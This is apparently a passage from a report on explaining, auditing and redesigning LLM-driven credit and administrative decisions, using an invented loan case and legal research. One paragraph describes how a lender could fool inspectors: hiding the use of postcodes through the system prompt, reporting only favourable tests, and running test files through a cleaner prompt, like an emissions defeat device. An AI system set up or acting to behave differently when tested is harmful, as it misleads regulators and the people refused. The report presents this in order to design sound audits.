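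Courts don't always take official reasons at face value either. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the American rule that judges review an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later, partly so that people don't have to argue against reasons that keep changing. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which was good enough in principle, because the evidence showed that it was contrived. These rules bind public bodies, and the lender is a private company. But in a dispute between a consumer and a private credit assessor, the Court of Justice also asked for the principles "actually applied".

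A justification would be nearly enough if the lender's policy required it to refuse everyone with under 12 months in a job. Any correct application of the policy would then have produced a refusal, and the postcode would make no difference to what she was entitled to. The cause of the decision matters when the rules leave room for judgement. If two people with the same finances could each properly be approved or refused, a factor such as postcode can decide which of them gets the loan. The model approved this applicant in 16 runs out of 100, so in practice there was plenty of room for judgement.

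The lender should therefore give both, as in the second letter. Górski might not object, since his abstract asks for a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, but Slosser and Olsen presumably would.

### When a model writes an official's reasons

EU law and national laws such as Germany's Administrative Procedure Act require public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, explains that these reasons are meant to inform the person affected and to let courts review the decision. Pesch also describes how a language model might help an official decide on a building permit application. The model drafts a complete decision with reasons, and the official checks it and then issues it, changes it or writes a different one.

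Two designs can produce the draft. In the first, a separate component, such as a program with fixed rules, decides whether to grant the permit, and the model only writes up the decision. The authority should then take the reasons from the rule program, which can list the rules it applied. In the second, the model writes the whole text freely and so decides the case itself. This design is much like the invented lender's system, and its stated reasons need the same tests.

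Pesch sees a particular problem in language models working with correlations, while legal reasoning depends on what she calls causality. In her example, a data protection authority fines a company because its processing was unlawful, because it had no legal basis, because the consent it relied on was invalid, because it had used a box ticked in advance. But each "because" connects a fact to a rule. The chain shows why the fine is right, and it would be just as valid if the authority had picked the company out of spite. A model that learned to write such chains perfectly would justify its answers very well, but readers would still not know what had determined them.

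The official's check can solve much of this. If she reads the file, works through the law and would have refused the permit anyway, the reasons in the draft become her own. The duty to give reasons is also meant to make officials assess cases carefully, and a fluent draft could undermine that, because approving a finished argument is easier than constructing one. *Record Sufficiency* reports the legal scholar Cobbe's suggestion that English law may need a way for the named decision-maker to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. An authority could get some evidence of this by counting how often its officials change or reject drafts, or by planting wrong drafts to see whether officials catch them, as the lender did with its credit officer.

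### Do people understand technical explanations?

Górski complains that ordinary people can't use what explanation software produces. He reports that even prospective users with legal training, who were used to facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of passages in which software had highlighted the words that mattered most to a model's classification.

For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several technical explanations of automated credit decisions, then questioned and interviewed them. They could not say that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR. The paper's summary describes the explanations as hard to understand and lacking information, and mentions problems arising from the different interests of the company and the person affected.

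These readers were lawyers looking at output designed largely for engineers. A refused borrower might find "22 times in 100" much easier to understand, or might read it as a promise. The lender can find out by giving the letter to 20 customers and asking whether the applicant is certain to get the loan if she waits four months, and whether her postcode made any difference. If several answer incorrectly, the lender should rewrite the letter.

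The explanations may also lack what lawyers need most. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection, company directors' duties and product liability. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods fall short, especially on correctness and on estimates of confidence in the explanation. Similarly, for *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert translated the Act's provisions into technical properties such as faithfulness, marking each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. Rejection rates with intervals would supply much of what Fresz and colleagues found lacking, at least for a single decision.

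### How a company can shape its explanation

A company can give a misleading explanation without lying. Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom it has with ordinary statistical models. They applied four methods of scoring inputs to a single prediction about one person and got markedly different results for which of 12 facts had mattered. In a German credit dataset with 20 facts per person, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. A company can pick whichever method or counterfactual is least embarrassing, and there is no technical standard for showing that it picked wrongly.

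It can also choose the model. When the researchers used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the credit data, fewer than half of them worked for a second model that had reached the same decision. With some medical data, the explanations of a model that was 96% accurate looked almost the same as those of a model trained on random labels, so a judge couldn't have told from the explanation whether the model had learned anything.

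These experiments predate prompted decision systems, which make it even easier to mislead people. The lender could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model never to mention postcodes. It could test ten changes and report only the three that suit it. It could also run an inspector's test files through a cleaner prompt than the one it uses for customers, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions when a car was on a test bench.

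Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, and that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. The advice is good, but the argument needs a qualification. The methods they compared divide up credit or choose among possible changes in different ways, and there may be no correct way to do so. But two opposing experts could both measure how often a named model rejects a named file with one postcode or another, because that is a matter of fact. The lender can still manipulate the explanation by choosing which facts to report.

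They also go too far when they call explanations useless once an examiner has access. The applicant has no such access, and no examiner will look at her case unless she complains. She would be unlikely to think of complaining about her postcode after reading the first letter.

### How a court or regulator can check the letter

Suppose a court appoints an expert to check the second letter. She first confirms that the model version, prompt, clause and case file in the stored record match what the lender described. She then reruns the case 100 times, sending the stored input to the provider's model through her own account so that the lender's software can't detect the test and behave differently. A result of 81 or 88 rejections would be consistent with the lender's figure of 84. A result of 70 would be hard to attribute to chance, since the 14-point difference has an interval of about 2 to 26,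 and the expert would have to find out what had changed. She can't rerun the case if the provider has withdrawn the model.

Because the lender chose which tests to run, the expert should do more than confirm its figures. She should also choose some changes herself and keep them secret until she has the results. Here she tries half the debt with 12 months in the job, a combination the letter doesn't cover. Over 400 runs of each version, the rejection rate at 12 months is 22% with the applicant's full debt and 12% with half of it, a drop of 10 points (95% interval about 5 to 15).

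So debt matters once her employment is no longer the main obstacle. The lender's statement that halving her debt made no measurable difference was accurate for her file as it stood, though its 100 runs could not have ruled out an effect of 10 points. But she would reasonably conclude from the letter that she could leave her debt alone while she waited four months. That would be bad advice, so the lender should correct the letter.

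Finally, the expert has to look beyond this applicant. She takes 400 past applications from the applicant's district and runs each one ten times with its own postcode and ten times with a postcode from the other district, 8,000 runs in all. The average rejection rate falls from 58% to 49%. The gap varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 25 points, so the interval for the average is

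9 ± 1.96 × 25 / √400

or about 6.5 to 11.5 points. Chance can't plausibly explain it.

For 400 applicants, 9 percentage points means about 36 extra refusals. The expert can't identify those 36 people, for the same reason that the lender can't be certain what decided the applicant's own run. The fair remedy would be to offer a new decision to everyone in the district whom the system refused, about 230 people at a refusal rate of 58%.

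## Building the system so that its logic can be disclosed

The court's expert needed thousands of runs because nobody had written down how the lender's system should weigh a short time in a job against a small loan. The lender could instead build its system around a written rule, and some people think the law should require this.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use models people can understand from the start. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

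Many explanation methods build a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so any simpler version must be wrong somewhere. The simpler model may also use different facts from the original. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A rule based on race could imitate it quite well, and the explanation for a prediction would then be "because they are black", although the original model never used race.

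Her main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 entries per person. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and object to it. COMPAS forms are also hard to fill in correctly, because if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

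Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an understandable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the understandable alternatives are.

Her objection to imitations doesn't apply to rerunning a case, because a rejection rate comes from the original model. But she also argues that complicated models rarely do much better on tidy data with meaningful entries. The invented loan file contains that kind of data, so the lender could have used a points table like SCHUFA's. A language model is more useful when the facts have to be found in letters and bank statements.

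### The French limit on self-learning algorithms

On 12 June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, because of the conditions attached. The authority must define the rules and criteria in advance, tell people that an algorithm made the decision, and disclose the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't disclose those features without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. It must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules, without the authority's control and validation, can't be the sole basis for a decision.

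A prompted model's weights are fixed, so it doesn't literally revise its own rules. But an authority that can't say how the model weighs the facts would struggle to meet the duty to explain. The model may also change without the authority's approval. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 68 test cases in March and April 2026. It answered 61 correctly in March and 67 in April, under the same model name, with no announced update and no user having validated the improvement.

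The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns a later challenge by a students' union over access to universities' admission algorithms. The Council let universities keep some details confidential, but required each to publish its criteria after admissions and say how far it had used algorithms. The decision did not remove the 2018 limit.

Neither ruling binds a private lender. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan instead links the right to an explanation with Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems. If a court agreed, a lender could hardly choose an opaque design and then argue that it was hard to explain.

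### Letting the model read and a rule decide

One way to keep the language model is to give it a smaller job:

1. People write the decision rule as ordinary code.
2. The model reads the documents and fills in a fixed set of facts, such as a start date.
3. Software checks that the facts are complete and in the right format.
4. The code applies the rule to the facts.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with direct prompting on American tax cases. With Gemini 3 Pro, direct prompting got 95% of the original yes-or-no questions right, compared with 87% for the rule-based design. When the task was to calculate the tax owed, the rule-based design did better, by 88% to 81%.

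The researchers then changed figures in the cases and the tax rules. On yes-or-no questions that involved a calculation, GPT-5's accuracy under direct prompting fell from 98% to 73%. With coded rules it stayed at 95%. The original questions were probably in many of the models' training data, which would have inflated their first scores. Some of the new questions may also have been harder, because their false answers were only 1% to 5% off. But accuracy fell to 85% even when only the rules had changed. A lender may change its limits several times a year, so it can't have a model applying the usual ones from memory.

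Direct prompting still did better on questions about concepts, such as whether someone counts as a dependant (90% against 81% with GPT-5). Forcing a story into fixed fields can lose information.

The system can also be designed to decline to answer. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tried this on tax calculations in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*. According to the figures Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 24% to 2% when the system could abstain. Its right answers also fell, from 76% to 50%, and staff would have had to handle the cases it declined, which were nearly half the total.

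Ordinary code has to do the last step, drawing the conclusion. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate contract clauses into logic and then report what a logic program would conclude. The models did not run the program, and all five sometimes reported a conclusion that contradicted its actual output.

### The loan case under a written rule

In the invented case, the lender now replaces its system prompt with this rule:

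- refuse anyone who has been in their current job for under 12 months
- refuse anyone whose debt repayments, including the new loan, would exceed 35% of income
- approve everyone else

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read a letter from the applicant's employer. It wouldn't need the model if she typed the figure into a form. The model reports 8 months, the rule requires 12, and the code refuses the loan. The code checks both conditions even if the first one fails, so the lender can also tell her that her debt is within the limit.

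The lender can now disclose the whole rule without citing rejection rates. It can write, "We require 12 months in your current job. Your employer's letter gives a start date 8 months before you applied." The applicant can check the start date against her own copy of the employer's letter, and she knows that if she stays in the job, she will meet the requirement four months after the date she applied.

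The lender still has to test the reading step. It should blank out her address before the model sees anything, which it could have done in the original system too. But the employer's address may also suggest where she lives. The lender runs four versions of the letter 100 times each:

| Version of the employer's letter | Runs reporting 8 months, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 |
| Reworded, with the same facts | 100 |
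| Employer's address in a different district | 100 |
| Added sentence about three years in her previous job | 94 |

In the other six runs, the model adds the time in the two jobs together and reports 44 months, and the code approves her. The same kind of mistake could hurt someone else. If a letter mentions that a long-serving employee was promoted three months ago, the model might report 3 months in the job.

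Irrelevant text caused a similar error at a real bank. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks company loans against the bank's policy. The prototype failed to flag that one application lacked covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain level. The file listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't match them to the correct loan.

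These tests are easier to interpret than the earlier ones because each letter has a correct reading. The lender can have staff read a few hundred past letters and count the model's mistakes. If they find none in n letters, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, so finding none in 300 letters would suggest a rate under 1%. The lender should also compare error rates between groups of applicants, since the model may read letters from small firms or in other languages less accurately.

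The lender needs to know that the reworded version states the same facts. Priest had two other models list every factual difference between each complaint and its rewrite, and checked whether the amounts and years matched exactly.

The lender can also require the model to quote the sentence it relied on and have software look for that sentence in the letter. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes a similar check that caught invented wording in facts taken from court opinions. A second model's opinion is weaker protection than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the mistakes that Jev, a typed decision model, made most confidently when grading text. For those mistakes, other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

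### Letting a model draft the rules

The invented lender's rule has only two conditions, but a real policy can run to dozens of pages. A model can draft the rules from the policy, experts can correct and approve them, and ordinary code can then apply them to every case.

The drafting seems fairly reliable. Voboril ran it five times on the 90 paragraphs of Erste Bank's corporate lending policy. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and all five included the 16 that an expert considered critical. The prototype then had the model apply the rules. The model correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy, found some that staff had missed, and raised some false alarms. Even if a bank disclosed such rules in full, it would still have to test how the model applied them.

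Code is especially useful when exceptions have exceptions of their own. Simpson and colleagues invented a law for spacecraft crews. Pilots must prove their flight readiness unless they are 60 or over, but that exemption doesn't cover orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. In code, a pilot passes if this is true:

flight-ready OR (60 or over AND NOT orbital) OR 1,000 hours

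Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours in all three runs. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to stress the exemptions, wrong rejections fell from 7 to 4, but 20 wrong approvals appeared. The code made no mistakes, though the researchers' company sells the system and the benchmark treated the code's rules as correct by definition. Claude Opus 4.7 also got every spacecraft case right in April 2026. Code's lasting advantage is that its answers don't change until someone changes the rules. But a mistake in a rule affects everyone, so the company tests new rules on cases whose answers experts have already settled.

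A model can also draft rules from data. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write rules for predicting which start-up founders would succeed, such as whether a founder had attended a top-50 university and had already sold a company or taken one public. Code applied the rules to 4,500 founders, a statistical filter discarded the unhelpful ones, and a formula weighted the rest. Of the founders this system picked, 37.5% had succeeded, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o prompted directly and 9% of all founders. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on a measure that also counts missed successes. The rules therefore lost little or no accuracy, and they gave the same answer every time. But nobody had approved them, and a lender that used university rankings would have to defend that choice.

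### When the rule is too rigid

The written rule refuses the applicant if she is one day short of 12 months, however little she wants to borrow. The original system at least approved her 16 times in 100. The rule itself may also be unfair, for instance to recent immigrants, although anyone can now see and measure this.

The model also still makes some judgements in the reading step. Suppose another applicant worked for her employer through an agency for six months before the employer hired her directly. If the rule doesn't define "current job", the model has to decide whether those months count, and the lender's records will show only a number. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. The lender's old instruction about irregular income would have this problem.

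Wang and colleagues re-examined 400 conclusions about confidentiality agreements by strict logic, and 89 that had been marked as following from the contract or contradicting it became undecided. This happened because ordinary legal language leaves many gaps, which a lawyer would fill without noticing but code can't.

### Scores that hide a judgement

For more flexibility, the lender could have the model score each application on named criteria and combine the scores with a published formula, for example:

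total = 0.6 × job stability + 0.4 × affordability

with each score out of 10 and approval at 6 or above. Suppose the model gives the applicant 4 for stability and 8 for affordability. Her total is 5.6, and the lender refuses the loan. Now suppose that with a postcode from the other district the model gives her 5 for stability. Her total becomes 6.2, and the lender approves it. The formula is completely public and doesn't mention postcodes, but her postcode has decided the case by changing a score called "job stability".

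Some neural networks are trained to predict named concepts first and base their answer only on those predictions. The concept scores can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). Leakage is weaker but still happens when each score can only be yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) presents ways to measure it.

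Scores for different criteria may also reflect a single overall impression (the halo effect). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 essay-grading models as the correlation that remained between criterion scores after accounting for each essay's general quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. It was close to zero for one group of trained human graders, but about the same as the model average for another. The wording of a criterion also matters, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

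The lender would therefore have to repeat its postcode and rewording tests on every score. It could make this easier by replacing broad criteria with questions that have checkable answers, such as whether the same employer has paid the applicant for six months in a row. The answer to such a precise question is almost a fact, so code can apply a rule to it.

### What a human signature adds

The remaining cases, which neither a rule nor a score handles well, can go to a person, but that person may still approve the system's mistakes. The invented credit officer signed 19 of 20 plainly wrong rejections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if correcting them took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

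Professionals may be less prone to over-relying on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that, in American courts, the first field trial of risk scores found no effect, and there is evidence that judges follow such advice less over time.

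If officers often overrule the published rule, it no longer describes how the lender decides. The lender should record a reason for every override and change the rule if the same reason keeps coming up.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies for rubber-stamping, including manageable workloads, written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and audits of a sample of agreements. It also recommends that people make their own judgement before they see the system's. This is much easier when the model only extracts facts. The officer can read the employer's letter, type in the start date and then see the model's answer. This takes about a minute and leaves a record of how often the officer and the model disagree.
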